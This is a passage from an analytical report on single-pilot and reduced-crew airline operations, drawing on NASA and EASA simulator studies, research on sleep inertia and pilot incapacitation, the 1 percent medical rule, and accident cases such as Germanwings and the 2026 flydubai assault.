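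One pilot flying alone never extended the flaps and touched down at 200 knots instead of about 140, exceeding the tyres' design speed. The aircraft ran off the side of the runway. A reduced crew also ran off the side, after landing harder than the aircraft's design limit. Both aircraft got back onto the runway before stopping. No two-pilot crew left the runway, though several also landed hard.

The reduced crews' poor landings are hard to explain. By the time of the approach, the two pilots had been working together for over 20 minutes, and in the other failures reduced crews worked about as well as normal crews once the captain had returned. Six crews are too few to tell whether something about this failure caused the difference. Individual skill also varied widely. One recently hired first officer was among the best performers, and a very experienced captain was the worst. *The Contributions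 of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, an FAA-sponsored report (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), lists how long a reduced crew takes to match a normal one among the questions that still need research.

### Noticing a failure and sharing the work

*Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) tested whether pilots noticed the failure. A small warning appeared when the two pilots' airspeed readings disagreed, and louder warnings followed. Sarter and colleagues report that 67% of two-pilot crews noticed the first warning before the louder ones, compared with 56% of reduced crews and 33% of lone pilots.

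In most of the Ames scenarios for supporting a lone pilot from the ground, the captain asked for dedicated help once a problem had arisen. Sarter and colleagues point out that this depends on the captain noticing the problem, and a slow failure with no clear alarm may go unnoticed until it is serious.

When the rudder trim ran away, the second pilot helped partly by adding physical strength. *Cutting Back?* (Werfelman, 2018) summarises NASA's overview of all six failures, which describes the physical effort of controlling the aircraft as significant and easier for two people to share. Two pilots also had more experience to draw on. Some knew how to use uneven engine thrust to counter the rudder or balance the fuel, and some knew that Grand Junction was nearby.

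Pilots made errors in every arrangement, including the two-pilot one, but lone pilots made more than reduced crews did. NASA had not finished analysing the errors when it published the overview.

### What the pilots thought

After each flight, pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, from 0 (low) to 100 (high), and the safety of the flight from 1 (completely acceptable) to 7 (completely unacceptable). The table gives the average ratings of the pilots who were flying.

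| Failure | Safety, lone pilots | Safety, other two groups | Workload, lone pilots | Workload, other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic leak | 4.3 | 1.3 and 2.3 | 53 | 29 and 35 |
| Broken drive shaft | 4.5 | 1.75 and 3.3 | 67 | 42 and 47 |
| Both generators lost | 4.8 | 2.5 and 3.0 | 74 | 64 and 65 |

Lone pilots rated their workload highest in every one of these failures, though the differences between the groups were not significant for any single failure. When the researchers combined the failures, lone pilots' workload was significantly higher than the other two groups'. Overloaded pilots dropped tasks, and that was when they made mistakes or left things out.

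Workload ratings from the normal flights are harder to interpret. Sarter and colleagues report that both captains and first officers rated reduced-crew flights as less work than two-pilot flights, and they suspect the study's design distorted some of the captains' ratings. The captain's rest would explain a lower rating from the captain but not from the first officer, who was flying alone. The normal two-pilot flight always came first, when the pilots were still getting used to the simulator, which may have raised its workload ratings.

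Pilots rated normal flights as safe with a two-pilot or reduced crew but unacceptable with a lone pilot. These ratings probably reflect what the pilots thought might happen if something failed. They are much stronger evidence of how vulnerable a lone pilot feels than of how well that pilot flies.

Pilots' opinions of reduced crews were more mixed, ranging from approval to rejection, although NASA's overview calls the safety of reduced crews unacceptable when something fails. One pilot saw no problem if the resting pilot could return within 90 seconds, but the experiment imposed a two-minute wait. Other pilots wanted two people to see a problem from the start. Pilots also thought resting in flight could help with fatigue.

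Most comments on single-pilot flight described it as dangerous, although some pilots thought a trained person on the ground would make it more acceptable. Airline pilots have an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but their ratings agree fairly well with the altitude losses, missed items and poor choice of airport in the single-pilot runs.

### A two-pilot cockpit with one seat empty

The lone pilots used a Boeing cockpit and procedures designed for two people, and they had trained only as part of a two-person crew. One had to unstrap himself to lower the landing gear. They had no ground pilot and no new automation. They could radio a dispatcher, but in the generator failure only one of the two radios worked, and crews who thought of calling decided against it because they would have stopped hearing the controller.

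The experiment therefore estimates what would happen if an airline removed one pilot from today's 737 and changed nothing else, the option that Rutten and colleagues rejected. It also resembles what can already happen on an ordinary flight, when one pilot collapses and the other has to cope alone. Every lone pilot in the experiment landed the aircraft, which is reassuring for that case.

The 737 is also an old design, which first flew in 1967. It lacks the screens on newer airliners that diagram each system and bring up the right checklist. Etherington and colleagues think this equipment would probably have made the generator failure much less stressful. In *Impact of Advanced Synoptics and Simplified Checklists during Aircraft Systems Failures*, Etherington, Kramer and colleagues report a later test of a version of it by Langley researchers. Twelve two-pilot crews flew a 737 simulator with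 electronic checklists, first the standard ones and then shorter ones alongside diagrams of the affected systems.

| Median time to complete the checklist | Standard checklist | Shorter checklist and diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic failure | 8.0 min | 4.7 min |
| Unreliable airspeed | 6.6 min | 2.5 min |

Both differences are significant. The savings of three to four minutes are larger than lone pilots' delay of about two minutes in starting the hydraulic checklist, so cockpit design can matter about as much as a missing pilot, at least for speed. But each crew used the new displays on its last flight, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The pilots' workload ratings did not fall significantly.

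That follow-up didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show how much they would benefit from better displays. Better displays would probably help a lone pilot find the right checklist and see which systems had failed. They would do less for the captain who selected the wrong mode, because he thought he knew what the aircraft was doing and had no reason to check. He needed something to detect that his action didn't match his intention, which is one of the hardest parts of the second pilot's job to automate.

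Both sides of the debate can cite the original experiment. It gives ALPA, the pilots' union, direct evidence that a lone pilot takes longer, misses more and can lose track of the aircraft. Kramer and colleagues themselves conclude that flying with fewer than two pilots would require a significant redesign of the automation. Supporters of smaller crews can answer that all the lone pilots landed, and that nobody proposes to fly passengers this way. Matessa and colleagues argue for smaller crews only if airlines introduce them properly, and Harris writes that most major manufacturers are working on aircraft designed for one pilot.

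The safe landings are weak evidence that flying with one pilot is safe. If six lone pilots faced each of the six failures, they landed 36 times without a crash. That record is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 8% in such emergencies, because pilots with an 8% chance of crashing each time would land safely all 36 times about 5% of the time (0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05). The two-pilot crews' landings are just as uninformative about rare crashes, so counting landings can't show that the two arrangements are equally safe.

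The experiment also made reduced-crew flying easier than it might be in practice, because the resting captain sat in his own seat, probably awake, and returned to duty after exactly two minutes. On a real flight, the captain might be deeply asleep in a bunk.

A direct test of single-pilot flight would put pilots trained to fly alone in a cockpit designed for one, with ground support, and give them the same failures as two-pilot crews. Researchers would also have to choose a two-pilot cockpit to compare it with. If better displays make two-pilot crews faster and more accurate, as the Langley follow-up suggests, the safety level a single-pilot airliner has to match will rise while manufacturers are still designing the aircraft.

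## The European safety study of flying cruise with one pilot

In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, which the resting captains in the NASA and FAA tests did not do. EASA, the EU regulator, hired a consortium to find out whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, led the work with the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and three smaller partners, on a budget of €930,000. According to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, the main EU manufacturers were already working on such flights and were confident of meeting the safety objective.

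The consortium published its overall findings in June 2025 in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. Zon and Roelen (2025) concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for eMCO, which is a weaker finding than that the concept is unsafe.

### Two and a half hours alone

Zon and Roelen expected a period with one pilot at the controls, or eMCO segment, to last 120 to 150 minutes. The 150-minute figure covers the time from when the resting pilot leaves until that pilot is back on duty, including time to wake up fully and hear what has happened. The segment can begin only in cruise, with the autopilot on, no significant failures and no expected trouble with weather or airspace. If any of this changes, the lone pilot ends the segment early and wakes the other.

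Pilots on two-pilot flights already nap in their seats. European guidance on this "controlled rest" allows up to 45 minutes of sleep, then 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot may take control. During the nap, the other pilot is effectively flying alone. An eMCO segment would be about three times as long, and the sleeping pilot might be in a bunk outside the cockpit.

Zon and Roelen analyzed 25 scenarios, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. For each, they described how a two-pilot crew copes and what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on interviews with manufacturers, published research, a survey and two simulator experiments.

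| Evidence | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey of European pilots, late 2023 | 6,300 usable responses | Pilots chose whether to take part |
| A320 simulator | 5 crews (10 pilots) | No comparison with two pilots awake |
| A350 simulator | 9 crews (18 pilots) | Resting pilots did not sleep, and no comparison with two pilots awake |
| Review of research on waking up | 70 studies | 68 took place in laboratories |

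### Asleep in the A320

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes the experiment in which the resting pilots actually slept. The researchers wanted ten crews to each fly two versions of the same flight. After ten months they had recruited only five, so each crew flew one version. The researchers paid travel costs but no fee, and they suspect that the politics of eMCO also put pilots off.

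The pilots arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours of sleep, and the simulated flight to Cape Verde began at 6 a.m. Half an hour later, the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit seat and the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the full 150-minute segment. For the other three, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The two crews who completed the segment faced the same two events about 40 minutes after it ended.

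Zon and Roelen report that 80% of the crews had high fatigue levels, meaning four of the five captains. With so few captains, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. In the two uninterrupted flights, the captains' average sleepiness rose from 5 on a nine-point scale to 8.5 after 90 minutes alone. Several captains thought they had had microsleeps, lapses into sleep lasting a few seconds, but the experimenters couldn't confirm this because only the first officers wore sleep sensors.

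The experiment can't separate the effect of being alone from the effect of a very early start, since no crew flew the same route with both pilots awake. The captains also had to do without the coffee and food they would normally use to stay alert. But some of what made them sleepy would happen on a real flight too. They avoided moving around or calling the cabin in case they woke the first officer.

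The engine fire produced the best evidence in favour of eMCO:

| Average time after the fire warning | Rest interrupted (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Throttled the engine back | 0.5 min | 0.9 min |
| Pushed the fire button | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| Released the first extinguisher | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Released the second extinguisher | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Cleared the warning | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

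The crews with a newly woken pilot did the urgent steps about as fast as the other crews. They took longer to clear the warning, but that step isn't urgent, and much of the difference came from one crew that took 11 minutes.

The test of waking up was fairly gentle, though. The interrupted first officers whose sleep the sensors recorded had slept for only 38 minutes on average, woke from light sleep and had almost four minutes before the fire started. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night would probably be worse. One of the three interrupted first officers also judged himself unfit to act, so his captain handled the emergency alone, doing both jobs and checking his own work. The captain managed, but with more effort.

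Crews whose rest was interrupted said it was hard to work as a team again, partly because the first officer had been out of touch for so long. One captain had slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up, and later wondered whether that was safe.

### How long grogginess lasts

People who have just woken up are often slow and disoriented, which researchers call sleep inertia. EASA wanted to know whether it was reasonable to assume that this lasts 30 minutes. For *Duration of Sleep Inertia*, Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues (2023) screened 1,413 abstracts and found 45 studies that had measured it. The results ranged from no inertia to 35 minutes. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 280 nautical miles in 35 minutes, so a lone pilot could easily have to choose an airport before the other pilot is fit to help.

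Almost all of this research took place in laboratories with healthy volunteers, who did tasks such as pressing a button when a signal appeared. In a separate review, Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon call it "hypothetical" to extend such results to pilots' performance. Short naps, bright light and caffeine looked like the most promising remedies, but nobody had tested any of them in an aircraft.

It is also unclear whether the fire times in the A320 were a sensitive measure of sleep inertia. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier write that sleep inertia generally affects speed less than accuracy, citing the 2023 review, but the review's summary reports that most studies found speed at least as impaired as accuracy. If the summary is right, the crews' normal speed is more reassuring than the experimenters suggest.

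### Deciding alone in the A350

Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, examined how a lone pilot makes decisions. Nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The junior pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone while the captain waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. When called, the captain returned within a few minutes, but the procedure barred him from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, to represent sleep inertia.

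In one scenario, a passenger fell ill off Portugal, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. Four first officers called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited until the doctor on board demanded a landing, when there was much more to do. Those who called early tended to have a lower workload.

One of the five who waited chose Lisbon while still alone because he had overlooked a notice that strong crosswinds had closed the airport. He found the mistake when he reviewed the decision with the captain, and they flew to Faro instead, which added only a few minutes. Zon and Roelen cite the case as a sign of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are. But Niedermeier and Buch record that another crew's captain, already back in the cockpit, also chose Lisbon at first because he had missed a notice. That crew changed its mind too. The two cases suggest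 that a second pilot is better at catching this kind of error than at preventing it.

In the other scenario, one hydraulic system failed while the first officer was alone and a second failed as the captain returned. All nine first officers worked through the checklists and switched off the correct pumps. On a scale from 0 to 10, their median rating for mental demand was 7.9, compared with 3.0 during the medical emergency. Two gave the maximum and two gave 0. One first officer accidentally disconnected the autopilot under the strain and noticed only because the disconnection set off another warning. Several pilots said the A350's automation had made the failure manageable and that it would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus.

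The returning captains seemed to catch up quickly. They rated their own situation awareness higher than the first officers did, and most said the aircraft's status displays made it easy to see what had failed. However, these are self-ratings, and the captains had been awake the whole time and away for about 40 minutes at most instead of two hours.

In 11 of the 18 flights, the captain broke the 15-minute rule, for example by calculating landing distances or taking part in the decision. Pilots called the rule artificial, and some wanted returning pilots to judge their own fitness. That would be risky, because the sleep studies found no clear relationship between how alert people felt and how well they performed. But a fixed rule can also delay the response to a failure. During the hydraulic failure, one first officer kept flying towards Iceland while he waited for the captain to be allowed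 to help, despite an aircraft alert to land as soon as possible.

Many pilots also worried about waking a captain unnecessarily. In the A320, captains had been reluctant to end a first officer's rest, even after realising that the closed airport met the agreed conditions for doing so.

### A loss of cabin pressure

Some emergencies require pilots to act before grogginess can wear off. If an aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people on board typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, according to FAA guidance that Zon and Roelen cite. Pilots therefore put on an oxygen mask before doing anything else.

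Zon and Roelen assume that an eMCO aircraft would begin an emergency descent by itself, but this would not protect the sleeping pilot in time. Even at a fast 6,000 feet a minute, the aircraft would lose only 1,500 feet in the first 15 seconds and would need more than four minutes to reach 10,000 feet, where people can breathe without a mask. In those first 15 seconds, the pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm, find a mask and put it on. Zon and Roelen say it is unclear whether anyone could do this.

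The lone pilot is awake and has a mask within reach, so the most likely result is that this pilot stays conscious while the resting pilot passes out and the aircraft descends. The lone pilot then has to check the descent, talk to controllers and find an airport, with nobody to take over if their mask fails. Two pilots awake at the controls can back each other up. When a pilot naps in the cockpit seat today, the other pilot can at least help with the mask, but a pilot asleep in a bunk may have nobody nearby.

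Researchers could answer part of the question fairly cheaply by waking pilots with an alarm and timing how long they take to put on a mask. The consortium's experiments did not include this test.

### Noticing that the lone pilot has failed

During an eMCO segment, equipment or procedures would have to detect incapacitation, because the other pilot is asleep. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) classifies cases as total or partial, and as obvious or subtle. An obvious case is a pilot who collapses, and a subtle one is a pilot who still answers the radio but has stopped thinking clearly.

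Zon and Roelen set the standard by a 1971 simulator study, in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated. Their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. A replacement for the colleague should do about as well, and none of the options the consortium examined does:

- **Body sensors and cameras** can measure heart rate, eye movements or brain activity, but no single instrument covers every kind of incapacitation. Sunglasses and changing light may confuse eye trackers, and pilots are unlikely to accept wearing electrodes.
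- **Software that looks for odd inputs** has little to work with in cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time.
- **A button the pilot must press at intervals**, as on some trains, detects only pilots who can't respond. To notice a collapse after 90 seconds on average, the system would have to prompt the pilot about every three minutes, or 50 times in a 150-minute segment.
- **Visits from cabin crew** every 15 minutes would find a collapsed pilot after seven and a half minutes on average. Subtle cases would be harder to spot, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

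False alarms are a problem for any detector, since each one would wake the sleeper and perhaps end the rest period.

The comparison with a human colleague may make two-pilot crews look safer than they are, because colleagues fall asleep too. In the consortium's survey, fatigue was the most common kind of incapacitation or impairment, and many pilots described dozing off in the cockpit or seeing a colleague do so. The survey can't show how often this happens across the industry, because pilots who had experienced such events were probably more likely to respond. A system that reliably detected drowsiness could also make today's two-pilot flights safer.

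The lone pilot may also need the toilet. Zon and Roelen want that pilot to stay strapped in at all times, in case of turbulence, but healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet visits on average, and the longest segment lasts two and a half. A pilot who can't wait has to leave the controls to a colleague who is still half asleep. Pilots in the A320 experiment thought toilet breaks might be a bigger problem than fatigue.

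### Checking one's own work

In ten of their 25 scenarios, Zon and Roelen conclude that a system or procedure would have to help the lone pilot check decisions and actions. These scenarios include a fuel leak, an engine failure and a change of route around a storm. They think software could check some predictable tasks, but they found nothing that could replace the second pilot's checks in general.

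The alternative is for pilots to check their own work, which is a less independent check. As an invented example, suppose a pilot makes a mistake in one entry out of 100. If a colleague misses one mistake in ten, one entry in 1,000 goes wrong. If the pilot misses half of their own mistakes, because whatever caused the mistake also hides it, one entry in 200 goes wrong, five times as many. Nobody in the study measured the real rates.

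### Why "not demonstrated" is different from "unsafe"

The burden of proof lies with whoever wants to change the crew, so a regulator that cannot tell whether a new way of flying is safer or more dangerous has to treat the case as unproven. EASA has in any case paused its work on rules for eMCO.

Much of the study's uncertainty comes from missing information. Manufacturers told the consortium that their aircraft would monitor the pilot and help returning pilots catch up, but did not explain in detail how. Zon and Roelen repeatedly write that they therefore could not estimate how well the systems would work. A manufacturer would have received the same verdict whether its detector was excellent or poor.

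The effect of aids for briefing a newly woken pilot is unknown. The equipment that the consortium could examine for detecting incapacitation is slower and less accurate than a colleague. The consortium found no general solution for cross-checking. An unpublished design could change the findings on briefing and incapacitation without doing much about cross-checking.

EASA's definition of eMCO calls for an equivalent *overall* level of safety, which would allow extra risk in cruise if the rest of the flight became safer. If cruise accounts for 10% of today's accident risk and flying it with one pilot raises that part by a fifth, total risk would rise by 2%. Better-rested pilots would then have to reduce the risk in the rest of the flight by about 2.2% to offset this. Zon and Roelen, however, mostly compare one scenario at a time, and they say their study cannot show whether pilots would be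 better rested.

Any such gain would shrink if airlines used the extra rest to make pilots fly for longer. The final report is inconsistent on this point. Its annex defines eMCO as a way to extend flight time, but its cost analysis assumes that the legal limits stay the same and therefore predicts no economic benefit. Pilots in the A350 experiment considered longer limits a safety problem. If a flight can legally reach its destination only because one pilot has slept, waking that pilot early may force the aircraft to divert, which gives the pilot flying alone a strong reason to delay asking for help.

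### One pilot for the whole flight

The consortium examined full single-pilot operations (SPO) only in a preliminary way, without experiments. The resulting report, by Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, starts with aircraft that one pilot can already fly. EASA has certified a range of small jets for one pilot, including the Pilatus PC-24 and several Cessna Citations, provided they carry specified equipment, such as a working autopilot in the HondaJet. Some small aircraft can land themselves after a passenger presses a button.

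The European design rules for large aircraft require a crew big enough to fly the aircraft safely, while the two-pilot minimum is in the separate rules for airlines. If lawmakers removed that minimum, a manufacturer would have to show that one person could control the flight path, avoid other traffic, navigate, communicate, run the systems and make command decisions in every phase of flight. The rules are stricter for large airliners than for small aircraft partly because an airliner can carry 10 to 100 times as many passengers.

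SPO shares some problems with eMCO, including self-checking, boredom and detecting incapacitation. Detecting incapacitation is harder in SPO because the pilot is also alone near the ground. An airliner on a normal approach descends at about 700 feet a minute, so if the pilot stopped flying at 1,000 feet and the aircraft kept descending, it would reach the ground in under 90 seconds. In the 1971 study, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was incapacitated.

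Rutten and colleagues conclude that at least four problems must be solved before SPO can be as safe as current airline flights: pilot incapacitation, long periods of inactivity, cross-checking, and the reliability of ground operators and their data link. They did not estimate how far the industry is from solving any of them, partly because manufacturers had not explained how they would meet their safety goals even for eMCO.

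## Accident and incapacitation records of one-pilot flight

In simulator studies, the experimenter decides when a pilot becomes incapacitated. Accident and medical records show how often this happens on real flights and how those flights end, both in airliners, where a second pilot can take over, and in small aircraft, where there is often no one else on board who can fly.

### How often airline pilots become incapacitated

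DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004), in *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, counted 39 US airline crew members who became unable to do any of their work between 1993 and 1998, and another 11 who could do only part of it. Four of the 39 died of heart problems. US airlines flew about 85.7 million hours in that period, so incapacitation occurred about once every 2.2 million hours. For an aircraft that could not survive a pilot's incapacitation, that rate is about 450 times the certification target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

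A lone pilot's risk would be lower, because these are aircraft hours and each aircraft carried at least two people who could fall ill. Assuming two pilots per aircraft, each pilot's rate is about 2.3 in 10 million hours, or 230 times the target. If every flight had carried only one pilot, that pilot would have been incapacitated on about 20 flights. To keep fatal crashes from this cause within the target, whatever replaced the second pilot could fail in no more than one in 230 incapacitations.

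None of the 39 incapacitations caused an accident, but two of the impairments did. In one, a captain's contact lenses distorted his view of the runway. In the other, an exhausted crew lost control of a cargo aircraft on approach. A second pilot who is just as tired offers little protection. DeJohn and colleagues suggest that a collapse is often obvious and the other pilot can deal with it, while impaired pilots may not know that anything is wrong.

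Some of the collapses nearly ended in disaster even with two pilots. During one approach, a Boeing 737 first officer had a seizure, pushed the right rudder pedal all the way and slumped over the controls. The aircraft descended to 1,000 feet in a banked turn before flight attendants could pull him away and the captain regained control. On a single-pilot airliner, software or a ground pilot would have to overcome the same force on the controls. Electronic flight controls could ignore the pilot's inputs, but the software or ground pilot would first have to establish that the pilot was incapacitated and not making an emergency manoeuvre.

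Newer figures are harder to compare. *Cardiac Inflight Incapacitations of U.S. Airline Pilots* (DeJohn, Mills and Hathaway, 2018) reports 173 cases between 1995 and 2015, including partial loss of ability. That is about eight a year, the same as the earlier study's 50 cases in six years, but it does not calculate a new hourly rate.

Australian records suggest a much higher rate. According to AIN's *Australian Study Examines Pilot Incapacitation* (2016), incapacitation affected about one in every 34,000 major-airline flights from 2010 to 2014. If those flights averaged two hours, that is one case per 68,000 hours, about 25 times the US rate for incapacitation and impairment combined. Differences in pilots' health are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so most of it probably comes from what each country counts and how thoroughly. Stomach and bowel illness was the main cause in Australia,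 followed by laser strikes, and the events usually had little effect on the flight.

The US counts are incomplete. Ding and Zinke (2024) report in *Pilot Incapacitation* that the FAA's registry covered only some of the reported cases, and the agency closed it in 2021. They also found that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, kept a separate database of reported incapacitations it had not investigated, and did not share it with the FAA. The estimate of one failure in 230 is therefore probably too lenient, at least if mild cases can also leave a lone pilot unable to fly.

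### The 1 percent rule

Many aviation authorities decide whether a pilot with a medical condition may fly by using the "1 percent rule", under which the pilot's chance of incapacitation must not exceed 1% a year. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of ICAO's manual of aviation medicine, derives it as follows:

1. The target for fatal accidents from all causes is one in 10 million flying hours. Medical incapacitation may account for a hundredth of these, or one in a billion hours.
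2. A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so a risk of 1% a year is about one in a million per hour.
3. A flight lasts an hour, and incapacitation is dangerous only in the first and last three minutes. This cuts the risk by a factor of 10.
4. In those minutes, the second pilot fails to save the aircraft only once in 100 cases. This cuts the risk by a further factor of 100.

Together, the last two steps reduce the risk from one in a million to one in a billion. According to the chapter, the rule can't apply to a solo pilot carrying the public because it depends on a second pilot taking over.

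The figure of one in 100 came from simulator exercises at a British airline, reported in 1984, in which the pilot flying pretended to be subtly incapacitated. Doctors made the result more pessimistic because the crews may have expected the event. Other simulator results vary widely:

| Simulated subtle incapacitation | Share ending in a crash |
|---|---|
| Study from 1971 | 25% |
| British airline, with a major system failure as well (500 runs) | 1.6% |
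| British airline, with no other failure (800 runs) | 0.25% |
| Assumption in the 1 percent rule | 1% |

If a quarter of incapacitations near the ground ended in a crash, a second pilot would cut the risk only fortyfold. Training probably explains much of the improvement after 1971. DeJohn and colleagues cite an international review that found 17 airline pilots died on duty between 1961 and 1968. Five of the deaths led to accidents, which killed 148 people. ICAO began requiring incapacitation training in the 1970s, and none of the 39 US incapacitations in the 1990s caused an accident. But a true rate of about 3.5 accidents per 100 million hours, 35 times the target, could also produce no accidents in 85.7 million hours. The airline record is consistent with the thousandfold reduction but too short to confirm it.

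Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the “1% Rule” as the Basis for an AAM Acceptable Level*, re-examined the rule for the FAA, which had not adopted it. They write the accident rate per hour as

accidents = N × [P × C + (1 − P) × Q]

where N is the rate of incapacitation, P is the share of the flight that is critical, C is the chance that incapacitation in that period causes an accident, and Q is the same chance for the rest of the flight. Using present-day flight data, they set N at 1.17 in a million and P at 3%. With C still at 1% and Q at zero, the result is 0.35 accidents per billion hours, comfortably within the target.

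They list the assumption that Q is zero among the weakest. If one incapacitation in 1,000 during the rest of the flight led to an accident, the rate would rise to 1.5 per billion hours, and cruise would contribute about three times as much risk as take-off and landing. The assumption is hardest to justify for eMCO, because the healthy pilot would be asleep. Simons and colleagues conclude that eMCO needs a new way of assessing medical risk. They add that Europe's existing medical limits would rule out pilots over 60 for these flights, along with those allowed to fly only with a qualified co-pilot.

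For a lone pilot with no backup, C and Q are both 1, so the accident rate equals the incapacitation rate. To meet the target, the pilot's annual risk of incapacitation would have to be below about 0.001%. The US cases from the 1990s imply an average of about 0.2% a year, and *Endogenous Risk Factors of Cardiovascular Diseases (CVDs) in Military Professionals*, a medical review, gives 0.25%.

Stricter medical examinations, which participants at NASA's 2012 meeting suggested, would not close a gap of that size. In the 2018 study, DeJohn and colleagues compared incapacitated pilots with others of the same age and found that known heart conditions did not reliably predict who would fall ill in flight. Of the 23 pilots with heart-related incapacitation, 15 had not been taking heart medication, had never been evaluated for a heart condition, or both.

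### When the only pilot falls ill

When an airline pilot is incapacitated, the other pilot usually keeps the event from becoming serious. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026) gives two examples from 2026. A Delta captain fell ill between Los Angeles and Boston, and the other pilot diverted to Detroit. On a Tarom flight from Amsterdam, the co-pilot collapsed at 35,000 feet, and the captain landed alone in Bucharest.

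Small aircraft have a much worse record. AIN reports that 70% of incapacitations in Australian general aviation, which is mostly private and other non-airline flying, ended in an accident or incident. Older records from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, include ten fatal accidents from incapacitation or other in-flight medical events. All ten happened on single-pilot flights, although most of the medical events were on airline flights. Heart attack was the most common cause of the fatal accidents.

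These figures support having a person or system that can take over from the pilot, but they exaggerate the danger to a single-pilot airliner. A private pilot who feels sick, lands safely and goes home may never report it, so the 70% probably leaves out many harmless cases. Some countries let private pilots fly alone with a 1% annual risk of incapacitation because they accept less safety in private flying. Airline pilots would be healthier on average, and every serious proposal includes a ground operator and an aircraft that could land itself.

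### Small jets and the Citation decision

Small jets certified for one pilot are closer to airliners in speed and equipment. Human-factors researchers examined 47 accidents and 237 incidents involving these jets and linked the hazards mainly to the lack of a second pilot to monitor the flight, share the work, help keep track of the situation and check decisions. The task analyses identified much the same functions. The researchers recommended courses in single-pilot resource management, the lone pilot's version of CRM, and a minimum level of flying experience. Without the number of hours flown, accident reports can't show whether flying with one pilot is more dangerous than flying with two.

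The FAA recently compared the accident rates of single-pilot and two-pilot flights in certain older Cessna Citation jets. It had certified these models for two pilots but granted exemptions that let specially trained pilots fly them alone. On September 25, 2026, it withdrew the exemptions, citing safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with their training conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). According to a summary published with the article, single-pilot flights had twice the accident rate of two-pilot flights. The training providers' failings, according to the same summary, included incomplete records, improper training and falsified records, and 13 of the 14 providers lost their exemptions or were refused them.

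The doubled accident rate may reflect missing training as well as the lack of a second pilot, because some of the lone pilots had not received the required training. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since an owner flying alone for convenience is probably less experienced than a professional crew. The FAA's finding is therefore stronger evidence about this exemption scheme than about single-pilot flight in general. Airlines are supervised much more closely, but a single-pilot airline would also rely on special training that regulators would have to check.

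The decision may not be final. In October, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a business aviation convention in Las Vegas that he supported exploring alternatives, according to *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* (Daleo, 2026). The main option is a supplemental type certificate, which is FAA approval for a change to an aircraft's design. Applicants would have to demonstrate equivalent safety through extra training and possibly modifications to the aircraft. A manufacturer of a single-pilot airliner would have to do something similar on a larger scale.

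### When a pilot is the threat

On March 24, 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during cruise. French investigators found that the co-pilot locked him out and deliberately flew the Airbus A320 into the Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Although the flight had two pilots, it was in effect a single-pilot flight for its last ten minutes.

On September 30, 2026, flydubai flight FZ1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv diverted to Tabuk in Saudi Arabia after violence in the cockpit. Saudi Arabia's interior ministry preliminarily found that the co-pilot had assaulted the captain, according to Khaleej Times' *Flydubai reserves further comment as probe into FZ1073 ‘terrorist act’ continues* (2026). The United Arab Emirates' attorney-general later alleged that the co-pilot attacked the captain with the emergency axe and planned to crash the aircraft into the terminal at Ben Gurion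 Airport, according to Pavithran's *flydubai incident* (2026). A medical report found that the captain's head injuries were consistent with such an axe. The investigation continues, and the allegations about the plan and motive remain unproven.

The captain resisted. A pilot travelling on board to fly the return leg noticed the cockpit door opening and closing and used the access code to get in. He restrained the co-pilot with help from cabin crew and passengers, then landed the aircraft with his own co-pilot.

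A second pilot adds both a possible attacker and a possible defender. If every pilot is equally likely to try to crash an aircraft, a two-pilot crew is twice as likely as a lone pilot to include someone who will. If nobody could stop a lone pilot, a second pilot would reduce such crashes only if colleagues stopped more than half of the attempts. Fellow crew members and passengers stopped the flydubai attack and contained the JetBlue captain in 2012, but nobody stopped the Germanwings co-pilot. Three well-known cases can't establish the true proportion, and there is no record of people who never tried because a colleague was beside them. An attempt would also be easier for a lone pilot, who wouldn't have to overpower a colleague or wait for one to leave.

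Most flights would have no spare pilots on board to help, unlike the flydubai flight. A single-pilot airliner might instead rely on an override from the ground, with the security risks described earlier.

### Aircraft that land themselves

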